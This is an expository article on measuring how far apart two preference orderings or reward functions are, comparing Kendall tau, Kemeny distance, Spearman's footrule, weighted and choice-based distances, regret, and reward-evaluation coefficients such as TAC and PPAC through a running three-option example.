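# Choosing a metric for how misaligned two preference orderings are

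## Preferences, distances and the harm a mismatch causes

A preference distance is a number that measures how much two sets of preferences differ. Economists use these distances to see how much the subjects of a choice experiment differ from one another, and voting theorists use them to find a consensus ranking close to many individual ones, as Nishimura and Ok note in *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations* (2022). AI researchers usually ask how close a learned objective is to the one its designers wanted.

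Most people who ask how far apart two preference orderings are want to know how much harm will result when a person or machine acts on the wrong one. The distance alone may not determine that harm, even with only three options.

### Rankings, utilities and rewards

The simplest thing to compare is a preference ordering, which ranks options from best to worst. Decision theorists usually assume that the ordering is complete and transitive. Complete means that the agent can compare any two options. Transitive means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), any ranking of finitely many options that meets both conditions can be represented by numbers, with larger numbers for better options. The numbers represent only the order, so 3, 2, 1 and 1000, 2, 1 stand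 for the same ranking.

A utility function contains more information than a preference ordering, because the relative sizes of the gaps between its numbers are meaningful. The encyclopedia's example is a traveller who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. We can find where Bangkok lies between the other two by offering her a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as prizes, and varying the chances until she no longer cares whether she gets the lottery or Bangkok. If that happens at a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, her utilities are 0 for Amsterdam, 0.75 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff. Multiplying these by four and adding one gives 1, 4 and 5, which represent her preferences equally well. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant are the only changes that preserve the information in a utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006)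 illustrates this kind of scale with temperature, where 43°C is as much hotter than 41°C as 29°C is than 27°C.

For a system that acts over many steps, researchers write the objective as a reward function, which scores every step by the state before it, the action and the state after it. The reward function is used to rank policies, which are rules for choosing actions, possibly at random, in each state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines the value J(π) of a policy π as the total reward it earns on average, with a discount factor γ that makes each step count for less than the one before. Policies with higher J rank higher.

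Reward functions that look different can rank all policies the same way. Doubling every reward preserves the ranking, and so does potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step, where γ is the discount factor, s and s′ are the states before and after the step, and Φ is any function of the state. In the discounted sum along a path, these terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, and no policy affects the starting state.

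Language-model training is usually a simpler case. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard setup. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use those comparisons to train a reward model that scores individual answers. The policy is the language model's probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

### Putting a number on the difference

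A function d is a metric if it behaves like distance on a map. It is never negative, and it is zero only between an object and itself. It is the same in both directions, so d(x, y) = d(y, x). A detour never shortens the trip, so d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). A pseudometric also allows different objects to be at distance zero. Skalse (2025), in *STARC*, a blog summary of a paper with the same title, explains that this suits rewards because two reward functions that differ only by a positive factor express the same preferences, so it seems reasonable to put them at distance zero.

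The straight-line distance between two reward functions does not measure how much their preferences differ. The underlying paper, *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), points out that scaling up a reward function can move it arbitrarily far from the original, while a tiny reward function lies very close to its own negative. For example, utilities of 10, 9 and 0 are about 121 away from 100, 90 and 0, although the preferences are identical. Utilities of 0.10, 0.09 and 0 are only 0.27 away from −0.10, −0.09 and 0, which rank the options in the opposite order.

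Subtraction can still be useful in narrower settings. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) studies decision rules that weight the features of each option. In the paper's model, if the learned weights differ from the true ones by at most ε in total, the loss from choosing by them is at most 2ε.

The Pearson correlation solves the problem of scale. To compute it for two lists of scores, we subtract each list's average from its scores, multiply the resulting deviations option by option and add up the products. We then divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations, which gives a number from −1 to 1. Adding a constant to either list, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change the correlation. These are exactly the changes that can be made to a utility function without changing what it represents. Correlation measures similarity,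 so it has to be converted before it can be used as a distance, because two lists in perfect agreement have a correlation of 1 but should have a distance of 0.

### Regret with three options

Regret measures the harm a mismatch causes. It is the true value of the best available option minus the true value of the option that the wrong preferences led to. Halpern and colleagues give a reason for looking at the resulting choice, which is that a reward model matters only insofar as optimising it produces a policy that fits human judgments.

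Suppose the true utilities are A = 10, B = 9 and C = 0, and two agents misjudge them. The first scores the options 9, 10 and 0, which gives the ranking B, A, C (Ordering 1). The second scores them 10, 0 and 9, which gives A, C, B (Ordering 2). Each ordering reverses exactly one pair. When all three options are available, the first agent chooses B and loses 1 unit of utility, while the second chooses A and loses nothing, even though it badly misjudges B.

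But A may not be available. Economists call the set of available options a menu, and Nishimura and Ok treat preferences mainly as a way to choose from menus of two or more options. There are four such menus when there are three options.

| Menu | Choice under Ordering 1 | Loss | Choice under Ordering 2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B | 1 | A | 0 |
| A, B | B | 1 | A | 0 |
| A, C | A | 0 | A | 0 |
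| B, C | B | 0 | C | 9 |
| Average | | 0.5 | | 2.25 |

Ordering 1 is worse on the full menu, but Ordering 2 is much worse on average. Correlation with the true utilities happens to give the same ranking as the average, at 0.98 for the first agent's scores and −0.34 for the second agent's.

Giving all four menus equal weight in the average is also an assumption. Ordering 1 causes a loss of 1 whenever A and B are both on offer. Ordering 2 causes a loss of 9, but only when the menu is exactly B and C. Ordering 2 therefore does more harm if that menu turns up more than a ninth as often as the two menus containing both A and B combined. Someone who is sure that A will always be on offer should prefer Ordering 2.

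A cautious person may distrust any set of weights and use the largest possible loss instead. Over these menus, that loss is 1 for Ordering 1 and 9 for Ordering 2. Researchers usually divide such figures by the range of the true utility, here 10, to compare problems. *Internal Pluralism* defines worst-case regret this way, as the largest regret in any situation divided by the largest range in any situation, which gives 0.1 for Ordering 1 and 0.9 for Ordering 2.

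Worst-case regret goes up once agents can choose at random. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues count every switch from one policy to another that scores at least as high under the wrong reward function. By the first agent's scores, a lottery with a 90% chance of B and a 10% chance of C is worth 9, the same as A. Its true value is 8.1, so switching from A to the lottery loses 1.9. By the second agent's scores, C is worth 9, and so is a lottery with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of B. Switching from that lottery to C loses 9.9 in true value. Worst-case regret is then 0.19 for Ordering 1 and 0.99 for Ordering 2.

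Averages are harder to normalise. *Internal Pluralism* divides average regret by the range as well, because some situations offer only low-stakes choices. The average range over the four menus is 7.5, and dividing the average losses by it gives 0.07 for Ordering 1 and 0.30 for Ordering 2. Dividing each loss by the range of its own menu and then averaging gives 0.275 for Ordering 1 and 0.25 for Ordering 2. Ordering 1 is now slightly worse because only one unit is at stake in the menu of A and B, and an agent that follows Ordering 1 loses all of it.

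### Regret has a direction

A distance gives one number for a pair of preferences, but regret gives two, depending on whose utilities count as the true ones. Suppose one party values A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, another values them at 0, 10 and 9, and all three are on offer. The first party loses 1 if they take the second party's favourite, B, and the second party loses 10 if they take the first party's favourite, A. No symmetric measure can match both losses. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), in which Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed the reward distance EPIC, states the direction of its bound, which covers the regret under one reward function of using the policy that is optimal for the other.

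Comparing a loss of 1 with a loss of 10 needs some care when the losers are different people. The encyclopedia's entry on decision theory warns that two travellers can share a ranking, and even give the same answers about lotteries, while one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option. Their utilities have no common unit. Dividing each loss by the loser's own range of utilities avoids this problem, and the losses are still unequal, since the first party loses a tenth of what was at stake for it and the second loses all of it.

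The gap between the two parties' losses narrows as more menus are included. Over all four menus, the first party loses 3 on average and the second loses 7.25, while the worst-case loss is 10 for both. This partly explains why a symmetric distance like STARC can rise and fall with worst-case regret, even though no symmetric distance could track the regret of a single choice.

### What has to be known first

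Calculating any of these regrets requires knowing which choices will come up. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) study when a person should delegate decisions to an AI system. They assume a probability distribution over the decisions that might arise, and add up the payoffs at stake in those the AI would get wrong, weighting each by the probability of that decision. They prove that being willing to delegate whatever decision arises requires near-perfect alignment, but that delegating one particular kind of decision does not.

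They also point out that a fixed list of menus doesn't account for differences in capability. A more capable agent has options that the person lacks, so it will face different decisions from the ones she would have faced. In the extreme case, she can be better off delegating to an agent that tries to minimise her payoffs, provided that the worst of its options is better for her than the best of her own. But the agent's additional options can also include much worse ones.

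Regret also requires knowing the true utilities, and the gaps between them must be meaningful. If B's true utility falls from 9 to 1, the average loss becomes 4.5 under Ordering 1 and 0.25 under Ordering 2. Ordering 1 is now the worse mistake instead of Ordering 2, even though the true ranking is still A, B, C and neither ordering has changed.

A ranking alone supplies neither the menus nor the utility gaps. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) observes that someone who always reveals the same ranking never reveals the gaps in utility behind it. Repeated, inconsistent choices are more informative, if one accepts a model of what causes the inconsistency. The Bradley–Terry model, which Halpern and colleagues describe as widely used for training reward models, relates the share of people who prefer one answer to the gap between the two answers' rewards. For example, a 73% preference corresponds to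 a gap of 1. But the model treats disagreement as noise around a shared judgment. If people actually want different things, the 73% may show only how many people prefer an answer, not how strongly they prefer it.

Social choice theorists often have only rankings to work with, so they measure the worst case, which they call distortion. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) defines it for utilities as the greatest achievable total welfare divided by the welfare of the chosen option, under whichever utilities consistent with the rankings make that ratio largest. According to *Metric Distortion of Social Welfare Functions* (2026), no meaningful guarantee is possible without restricting the utilities, so one common approach assumes that each voter's utilities are non-negative and sum to one. With that assumption, 10, 9, 0 becomes roughly 0.53, 0.47, 0, and 10, 1, 0 becomes 0.91, 0.09, 0. This would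 not settle the three-option case, because both sets of utilities fit the ranking A, B, C but still lead to opposite conclusions about which wrong ordering does more harm on average.

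## Kendall tau: counting the pairs ranked in opposite order

When two rankings are all we have, the obvious way to measure their disagreement is to count the pairs of options they put in opposite order. This count is called the Kendall tau distance, after the statistician Maurice Kendall, who introduced it in 1938. *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance* (Can and Storcken, 2013) lists many other names for it, including swap distance, bubble-sort distance and inversion metric, and traces its use back to Cramer in 1750.

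A set of n options has n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the distance runs from 0 for identical rankings to n(n−1)/2 for reversed ones. To compare results across lists of different lengths, statisticians convert the count into a coefficient between −1 and 1. If P pairs are in the same order in both rankings and Q are in opposite order, the coefficient is (P − Q) divided by the total number of pairs.

In the running example, Ordering 1 (B, A, C) reverses A and B, and Ordering 2 (A, C, B) reverses B and C. Each has a distance of 1 from the true ranking and a coefficient of (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Yet the average loss over the four menus was 0.5 for Ordering 1 and 2.25 for Ordering 2. The rest of this section mostly covers how to distinguish them.

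### Swaps and ties

The distance is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that turns one list into the other. Van Doorn, Westfall and Lee (2021), in *Using the weighted Kendall Distance to analyze rank data in psychology*, give the example of two people ranking soft drinks, one as Coke, Pepsi, Fanta, Sprite and the other as Pepsi, Coke, Sprite, Fanta. Two pairs are in opposite order, and two swaps make the lists match. These two counts are always equal. Swapping neighbours changes the order of only that pair, so each swap removes at most one disagreement. As long as the lists differ, at least one pair of neighbours in the first list is in the opposite order in the second, so there is always a swap that removes a disagreement.

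Ties complicate the coefficient. If an agent is indifferent between A and B, that pair is neither in the same order as the true ranking nor in the opposite one. The usual remedy is a version called tau-b:

τ_b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

Here X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the first ranking and Y₀ the number tied only in the second. An agent that is indifferent between A and B but puts both above C has P = 2, Q = 0 and one tie, so its tau-b is 2/√6, or 0.82, which is higher than the 0.67 it would average by breaking the tie with a coin flip. An agent indifferent between B and C also gets 0.82, although the options it ties differ by 9 units of utility instead of 1.

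### Kemeny's axioms

The mathematician John Kemeny gave the strongest argument for the plain count in 1959. He wrote down conditions that a distance between rankings ought to meet and found that only one distance meets them. *Novel Distance Measures for Vote Aggregation* (2012) sets the conditions out for rankings without ties:

- The distance is a metric.
- Relabelling the options does not change it.
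- If a ranking lies between two others, the distances to it add up exactly to the distance between those two. A ranking lies between two others if, on every pair, it agrees with at least one of them.
- The smallest distance above zero is 1, which only fixes the unit.

Kemeny's fifth condition was that a disagreement counts the same however far up the list it occurs. Can and Storcken prove that this follows from the other four conditions, so someone who thinks mistakes at the top are worse can't reject the fifth alone. Their proof can be shown on the running example. Let t be the distance added by swapping the top two options, and b the distance added by swapping the bottom two. One way to reverse A, B, C is to go through Ordering 1, in the steps B, A, C, then B, C, A, then C, B, A, which adds up to t + b + t. Another is to go through Ordering 2, in the steps A, C, B, then C, A, B, then C,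 B, A, which adds up to b + t + b. All the intermediate rankings lie between A, B, C and C, B, A, so both routes must have the same total, and therefore t = b.

So to get a distance that distinguishes Ordering 1 from Ordering 2, we have to drop one of the seemingly reasonable conditions. Dropping the third lets swaps at different positions add different amounts to the distance, and dropping the second lets some options matter more than others.

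Kemeny also allowed ties. The Kemeny distance adds 2 for each reversed pair and 1 for each pair tied in only one of the rankings, so indifference counts as halfway between agreement and reversal. Without ties, it is twice the number of reversed pairs, and many writers halve it and use the names Kendall tau distance and Kemeny distance interchangeably.

Social choice theorists still use the distance as a proxy for how much a person dislikes an outcome. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) assumes that voters prefer a collective ranking with a smaller Kemeny distance to their own, and justifies this partly by the axioms. On that assumption, a voter who ranks the options A, B, C would be indifferent between Ordering 1 and Ordering 2. But the axioms only describe how a measure of disagreement should behave, and none of them involves a choice or a loss.

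### Spearman's footrule

Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each option has moved between the two rankings, instead of counting pairs. A and B have each moved one place in Ordering 1, and B and C have each moved one place in Ordering 2, so the total is 2 in both cases.

In 1977 Persi Diaconis and Ronald Graham proved that the footrule is never smaller than the number of reversed pairs and never more than twice as large. *Generalized Distances between Rankings* (Kumar and Vassilvitskii, 2010) gives a three-item example that reaches the upper limit, in which moving the first item to the end reverses two pairs and gives a footrule of 4. Completely reversing a long list comes close to the lower limit. With ten items, it reverses 45 pairs and gives a footrule of 50. According to Ekhad's *Explicit Expressions for Many mixed moments of the Number of Inversions*, the correlation between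 the two measures approaches 3/√10, or about 0.95, as random rankings get longer.

The inequality is useful for finding a consensus among many rankings. Finding the ranking with the fewest total reversed pairs is NP-hard, but a matching algorithm quickly finds the ranking with the smallest total footrule. As Kumar and Vassilvitskii explain, this ranking has at most twice as many reversed pairs as the best possible consensus. The footrule adds little for predicting harm, though, because, like Kendall tau, it treats the two wrong orderings alike.

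### Weights for position, item and similarity

Kendall tau counts a swap at the top of a list the same as a swap in the middle, a problem that people who build search engines noticed long ago. Farnoud, Milenkovic and Touri (2012), in *A Novel Distance-Based Approach to Constrained Rank Aggregation*, illustrate it with a list of the ten best cities to live in. Swapping Melbourne and Vienna at the top is a more noticeable change than swapping Toronto and Calgary in the middle, but each adds 1 to the distance. They also cite data showing that clicks fall steeply after the first search result and slowly after that.

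Kumar and Vassilvitskii generalise Kendall's distance in three ways. Each keeps the sum over reversed pairs but gives the pairs different weights.

Position weighting gives each swap between neighbouring positions a weight. For each item, we add up the weights of the swaps along its path and divide by the number of places it moves. A reversed pair contributes the product of its two items' average weights. Suppose swapping first and second place has weight 1 and swapping second and third has weight 0.5. Ordering 1 is then at distance 1 × 1 = 1, and Ordering 2 is at distance 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

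With item weights, a reversed pair contributes the product of its two items' weights. In search, the weight is a document's relevance, so the natural equivalent here is an option's true utility. Weights must be positive and C is worth 0, so we can add 1 to each utility to get 11, 10 and 1. Ordering 1 then has a distance of 110, and Ordering 2 has a distance of 10.

With similarity weights, each reversed pair adds the distance between its two items to the score, so swapping near-duplicates adds almost nothing. If that distance is the gap in true utility, Ordering 1 scores 1 and Ordering 2 scores 9.

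| Measure | Ordering 1 | Ordering 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed pairs | 1 | 1 |
| Spearman's footrule | 2 | 2 |
| Position weights | 1 | 0.25 |
| Item weights | 110 | 10 |
| Similarity weights | 1 | 9 |
| Loss when A, B and C are all on offer | 1 | 0 |
| Average loss over the four menus | 0.5 | 2.25 |

Weighting the top more heavily helps when all three options are always available, but it can mislead when some may be missing. Some extra weight is justified because the order of the top pair decides more choices. Suppose each option is available with probability q, independently of the others. The order of A and B decides the choice whenever both are available, which has probability q². The order of B and C decides it only when both are available and A is missing, which has probability q²(1 − q). But the gap between B and C is nine times the gap between A and B, so Ordering 2 does more harm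 on average when q is below 8/9. Farnoud and colleagues concede in a footnote that readers of a long list may care about the worst entries as much as the best. Someone who mainly wants to avoid C would want to weight the bottom more heavily.

The item weights fail for a different reason. Adding a constant to a utility function changes these distances, even though the function still represents the same preferences. If we add 100 to the utilities instead of 1, the distances become 11,990 and 10,900, and the two orderings look almost equally bad. Utility gaps don't change when we add a constant. The similarity-weighted distance is also easy to interpret, as the total loss over all menus of two options. But computing it requires knowing the utilities, and Kendall's distance was attractive because it needs only rankings.

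Position weights can also break the triangle inequality. Kumar and Vassilvitskii state that their position-weighted distance satisfies it, but with the swap weights above it doesn't. The distance from A, B, C to C, B, A is 2.06, while the distances along the route through A, C, B and C, A, B add up to only 0.25 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.5. Their argument relies on a result for fixed item weights, but here the weights depend on which two rankings are being compared. Farnoud and colleagues' version gives each swap of neighbours its own weight and defines the distance as the smallest total weight of any series of swaps that turns one ranking into the other, so a detour can never be shorter than the distance itself.

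There is only indirect evidence that weighting helps in practice. Kumar and Vassilvitskii took about 80,000 Yahoo! search queries and compared the order of the results with the order of their clicks. Adding position weights raised the correlation between Kendall's distance and the footrule from 0.960 to between 0.974 and 0.978. This shows that the weighted measures agree better with each other, but not that either agrees with what users wanted. Kumar and Vassilvitskii acknowledge that they had no ground truth to test against.

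Weights work better when there is a reason for them outside the data. Van Doorn and colleagues reanalysed a study in which 158 people put six events of September 11, 2001 in order. Some of the order follows from logic, since a plane must hit a tower before the tower falls, but people have to remember when the crash in Pennsylvania happened. The researchers wanted to measure memory, so they gave more weight to the events that test it. Two participants who had each reversed two pairs then scored 1.25 and 3.

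### Comparing a reward function with a person's ranking

AI researchers have started to use tau-b to check reward functions. Most reward distances compare a candidate with the true reward, which designers usually don't have. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) compares the candidate with a person's ranking instead. The person ranks a set of trajectories, records of what an agent did from start to finish. The reward function ranks the same trajectories by their return, the discounted sum of the rewards along the way. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) is the tau-b between the two rankings. In the formula above, P is the number of pairs the two rankings put in the same order, Q is the number they put in opposite order, X₀ counts pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ counts pairs tied only for the person. If the person has compared only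 some of the pairs, the coefficient uses only those.

In the paper's example, a reward function for a self-driving car gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driving style that crashes one time in ten is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The other five pairs among the four outcomes are in the right order, so the TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

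The coefficient depends only on order, so changes to the reward that preserve the order don't affect it. Muslimani and colleagues prove that multiplying the reward by a positive number and adding a constant has no effect if trajectories go on forever. If episodes can end early, adding a positive constant at every step favours longer episodes and can change the order. Potential shaping also has no effect, as long as the trajectories in each compared pair start from the same state or the same distribution of states, because the shaping terms that don't cancel depend on the start.

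A person can rank only so many trajectories. To find out how many are enough, the researchers scored 54 reward functions for a small grid world on 1,200 trajectories and on smaller samples. The average rank correlation with the scores from the full set was 0.83 for samples of 12 trajectories, 0.93 for 25, and 0.98 for 100. The sample has to be varied, because trajectories from one part of the task can't expose a fault in another.

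They then tested whether the TAC helps people choose reward functions. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners compared pairs of reward functions for an agent that looks for food and water on a 4 × 4 grid, and chose one from each pair. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its real objective is to spend as little time hungry as possible. Participants picked the reward function that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% when they also saw the TAC of each, and 95% when they saw the TAC with a plot of the two rankings. Every participant worked under all three conditions, and their average rating of the mental workload, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 in the first to 1.96 in the second and 1.83 in the third.

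The gains are large, but the reward functions in most pairs differed greatly in quality. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward function averaged fewer than 2 steps without hunger, compared with about 30 to 50 for the better one and 96 for an optimal agent. The "expert" ranking also came from the same measure later used to decide which reward function was better. The study therefore shows that a TAC score helps people spot a broken reward function when the reference ranking is right, but not that a reward function with a TAC of 0.8 does less harm than one with 0.7.

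### From score to training objective

A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, first published in January 2026), gave 11 practitioners the harder task of setting all eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should land between two flags. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of video clips and marked the better landing in each, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. Five participants saw the return that their current weights gave each clip, and the other six also saw the TAC. Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad in 20% of attempts for the first group and 63% for the second. With so few participants, the difference is only just significant (p = 0.042 in a one-sided test). Participants who saw the TAC still changed their weights 44 times on average.

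That effort led the researchers to automate the search. A count of pairs is a poor target for training because a small change to the weights usually leaves every pair in the same order, so the score doesn't change. Their Soft-TAC replaces the count with a smooth function. For each labelled pair, it subtracts the other trajectory's return from the preferred one's, multiplies the difference by a constant α and applies the tanh function, which maps any number to the range from −1 to 1. The average over all pairs approaches the TAC as α grows. In that limit, if the labels contain no errors and some available reward function fits them all, the best-scoring reward functions are exactly those that put every labelled pair in the right order.

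The standard alternative to Soft-TAC is the cross-entropy loss of the Bradley–Terry model. This loss keeps growing as the model gets a pair more wrong, so a few bad labels can strongly affect the result. Soft-TAC levels off, so a pair that the model gets badly wrong has almost no influence on training. Muslimani and colleagues consider this an advantage because such pairs are often labelling mistakes. But the model may also get a pair badly wrong because it has missed something serious, and Soft-TAC would give that pair just as little weight.

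In three standard tasks, Soft-TAC did somewhat better than cross-entropy or about the same, with no statistically significant difference in the main measure. Lunar Lander agents reached the pad in 70% of attempts with Soft-TAC, 50% with cross-entropy and 100% with the built-in reward function. The clearest result came from the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the researchers used 1,429 comparisons of lap times to learn how much weight to give progress along the track. Cross-entropy produced a weight of 0.5 and Soft-TAC a weight of 7.0, compared with a default of 1.0. Laps averaged 277.7 seconds with cross-entropy, 276.0 with the default and 270.7 with Soft-TAC. Cross-entropy had stalled because large corrections from a few misclassified pairs cancelled the signal from the rest.

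### Ranking policies instead of trajectories

Wang, Ou and colleagues argue in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (AAAI 2026) that pairwise comparison is too coarse to tell a very good reward function from a fairly good one. They propose instead the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), which tests whether a reward function can put a whole series of policies in the right order.

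The method builds the series of policies from pairs of trajectories in which someone has marked the better one. It first trains a policy to imitate the rejected trajectories. It then uses the preferred trajectories to estimate how good each action is if an expert takes over afterwards. It shifts the imitating policy towards the better actions in small steps and keeps some of the intermediate versions. Wang and colleagues prove that every step improves the policy if the estimates are exact, so the correct order is known without access to the true reward. The candidate reward function scores each version on simulated runs. PPAC is the Spearman correlation between the resulting order and the correct one, averaged over starting points.

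Spearman's correlation is the Pearson correlation from the previous section, applied to ranks instead of scores. In the running example it is 0.5 for both wrong orderings, so, like Kendall's coefficient, it can't distinguish between them.

Wang and colleagues tested five reward functions designed to have a known order of quality. The tasks were DoorKey, in which an agent must find a key and open a door, and HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. The flawed rewards added a small or large bonus for something irrelevant, such as reaching a particular square.

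| Reward function | TAC, DoorKey | PPAC, DoorKey | TAC, HalfCheetah | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| True reward with potential shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Small irrelevant bonus | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Large irrelevant bonus | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Constant (DoorKey) or random (HalfCheetah) | −1.00 | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.93 |

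PPAC puts the rewards in the intended order and TAC does not. This is weaker evidence against pairwise comparison than it seems, because every preferred trajectory in the test came from one fully trained policy and every rejected one from a half-trained policy. The pairs were therefore nearly alike, and a reward function that ranked one correctly would tend to rank them all correctly. Muslimani and colleagues had recommended a varied sample for this reason. Kendall's coefficient would also work on an ordered list of five policies, which is equivalent to ten ordered pairs. PPAC's advantage probably comes from the intermediate policies it creates.

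Those policies depend on strong assumptions. PPAC assumes that the preferred trajectories come from a single expert who is optimal under the true reward. In ordinary preference data, the preferred trajectory is only the better of two, so a mediocre one may be preferred in one comparison and rejected in the next. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee of steady improvement fails if there is too little data to estimate the expert's values, and that a high score is evidence for a reward function only in situations the trajectories cover.

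PPAC addresses the size of gaps by keeping policies at roughly even intervals of estimated value. Swapping two neighbours therefore means about the same loss anywhere in the list, although real options are rarely spaced this evenly.

### The pairs that decide

However many options are available, the loss from a choice is the gap in true utility between the best one and the one the agent takes. The average loss is therefore a sum over reversed pairs, where each pair contributes its utility gap multiplied by the probability that its two options are the best available and the one taken. In the running example, the gap is 1 in half of the menus for Ordering 1 and 9 in a quarter of them for Ordering 2. Kendall's distance counts every reversed pair equally, as if all pairs had the same gap and the same probability.

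With more options, most pairs may never affect the outcome. An agent that correctly puts the best of ten options first but ranks the other nine backwards reverses 36 of the 45 pairs. This gives a coefficient of −0.6, but the agent loses nothing as long as the best option is available. A later section covers how much loss is possible at a given coefficient.

The self-driving car example shows that a high coefficient needs the same care. The reward function with a TAC of 0.67 ranked driving that crashes one time in ten above staying parked. Another reward function could get the same 0.67 by ranking staying parked above a safe trip, with everything else in the right order. If the car can drive safely, the first reward function does no harm, because a safe trip still ranks highest, but the second keeps the car parked. If the best driving the car can manage crashes one time in ten, the second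 correctly keeps it parked, while the first makes it drive anyway.

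## Distances based on which option each preference would choose

Kendall's distance counts a reversed pair whether or not it ever affects a choice. Some economists instead call two preferences far apart if the people who hold them would often choose differently. Nishimura and Ok illustrate the difference with the 2020 US presidential election. Two voters who prefer both main tickets to the Greens and the Libertarians, and disagree only about Trump and Biden, have a Kendall distance of 1 and vote for different candidates. Two Trump supporters who disagree only about the Greens and the Libertarians also have a Kendall distance of 1, but they both vote for Trump.

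### The probability of choosing differently

Baldiga and Green (2010), in *Choice-based Measures of Conflict in Preferences*, define the distance between two rankings as the probability that they disagree about the best option on a random menu of options. Let ν(S) be the probability of menu S, and let c₁(S) and c₂(S) be the best options on S according to the first and second rankings. The distance is the sum of ν(S) over all menus where c₁(S) ≠ c₂(S).

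Suppose the four menus in the running example are equally likely. Ordering 1 (B, A, C) leads to a different choice from the true ranking on two of them, the full menu and the menu of A and B. Ordering 2 (A, C, B) differs from it only on the menu of B and C. Their distances from the true ranking are therefore 0.5 and 0.25. Ordering 1 is farther away, even though its average loss over the same menus is smaller (0.5 compared with 2.25).

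Computing the distance requires choosing ν, and different choices give different metrics. If every menu is a pair and all pairs are equally likely, the result is Kendall's distance divided by the number of pairs. If every option is always available, the distance is 0 when the two rankings have the same top option and 1 otherwise.

These choices can reverse which of two rankings is closer to the true one. If we add a fourth option, so that the true ranking is A, B, C, D, we can compare it with B, A, C, D and with A, D, C, B. When only pairs are offered, the distances are 1/6 and 3/6, respectively. When all four options are always available, they are 1 and 0. If all eleven menus of two or more options are equally likely, both distances are 4/11.

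Baldiga and Green mostly study distributions that make all menus of the same size equally likely. Under these distributions, a swap near the top counts at least as much as one lower down. Swapping two neighbours changes the choice only on menus that contain both of them and nothing ranked above them, and a higher pair has at least as many such menus of each size because more options rank below it. Ordering 1 can therefore never be closer to the truth than Ordering 2 under these distributions. It is closer only if the menu of B and C comes up more often than the two menus containing both A and B combined, which could happen if A is usually sold out.

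Kemeny's result that only one distance meets his axioms doesn't apply here because Baldiga and Green weaken his third condition. They require distances to add up only along routes on which no menu's choice changes twice. Going from C, B, A to A, B, C through Ordering 2 changes the choice on each of the four menus once, and the steps add up to 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1. Going through Ordering 1 changes the choice on the full menu twice, from C to B and then from B to A, so the steps add up to 1.25.

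### Comparing the best options menu by menu

Nishimura and Ok's top-difference semimetric ("semimetric" is their word for a pseudometric) also covers preferences with ties and gaps. For each menu S, let M₁(S) and M₂(S) be the sets of options that nothing else on the menu beats under each preference. The distance counts the options that are in one set but not the other, and adds up these counts over all menus:

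D = Σ |M₁(S) △ M₂(S)|

When both preferences are strict rankings, each menu from which they choose different options adds 2 to D. D is therefore 4 for Ordering 1 and 2 for Ordering 2, while the Kemeny distance is 2 for both. Dividing D by 8, its value for opposite rankings of three options, gives the same 0.5 and 0.25 as before.

The difference in D between high and low swaps grows quickly with the number of options. With five options, swapping the top two changes the choice on eight menus, so D is 16, while swapping the bottom two changes it on one, so D is 2. Each swap of neighbours counts half as much as the swap one place higher, so on strict rankings D is one of the position-weighted distances that Farnoud and colleagues proposed.

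Twenty options have more than a million menus, but nobody has to go through them all. For strict rankings of n options, Nishimura and Ok derive a shortcut:

D = 2(2ⁿ − 1) − Σ 2^(b(x) + 1)

The sum runs over the options, and b(x) is the number of options that both rankings place below x. For Ordering 1, b is 1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, so D = 14 − (4 + 4 + 2) = 4.

A tie counts half as much as a reversal. An agent that is indifferent between A and B but puts both above C has a distance of 2 from the true ranking, and one that puts A first and is indifferent between B and C has a distance of 1. Tau-b gave both agents 0.82.

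The preferences don't have to be complete or transitive, as long as strict preferences never form a cycle. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C but has no view on A and C. On the menu of A and C, both options count as best, so the distance D between her preferences and the true ranking is 1. If she preferred C to A, the full menu would have no best option and D could not be used.

Indifference and inability to compare have the same effect on D, because in both cases the person might choose either option. Someone who is indifferent among all options is therefore at distance zero from someone who can't compare any of them. But D distinguishes having no opinions from having wrong ones, which the Kemeny distance can fail to do. For example, with four options, the ordering A, D, C, B is at Kemeny distance 6 from A, B, C, D, and so is a person with no opinions. Under D, the ordering is at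 distance 8 and the person with no opinions is at distance 17.

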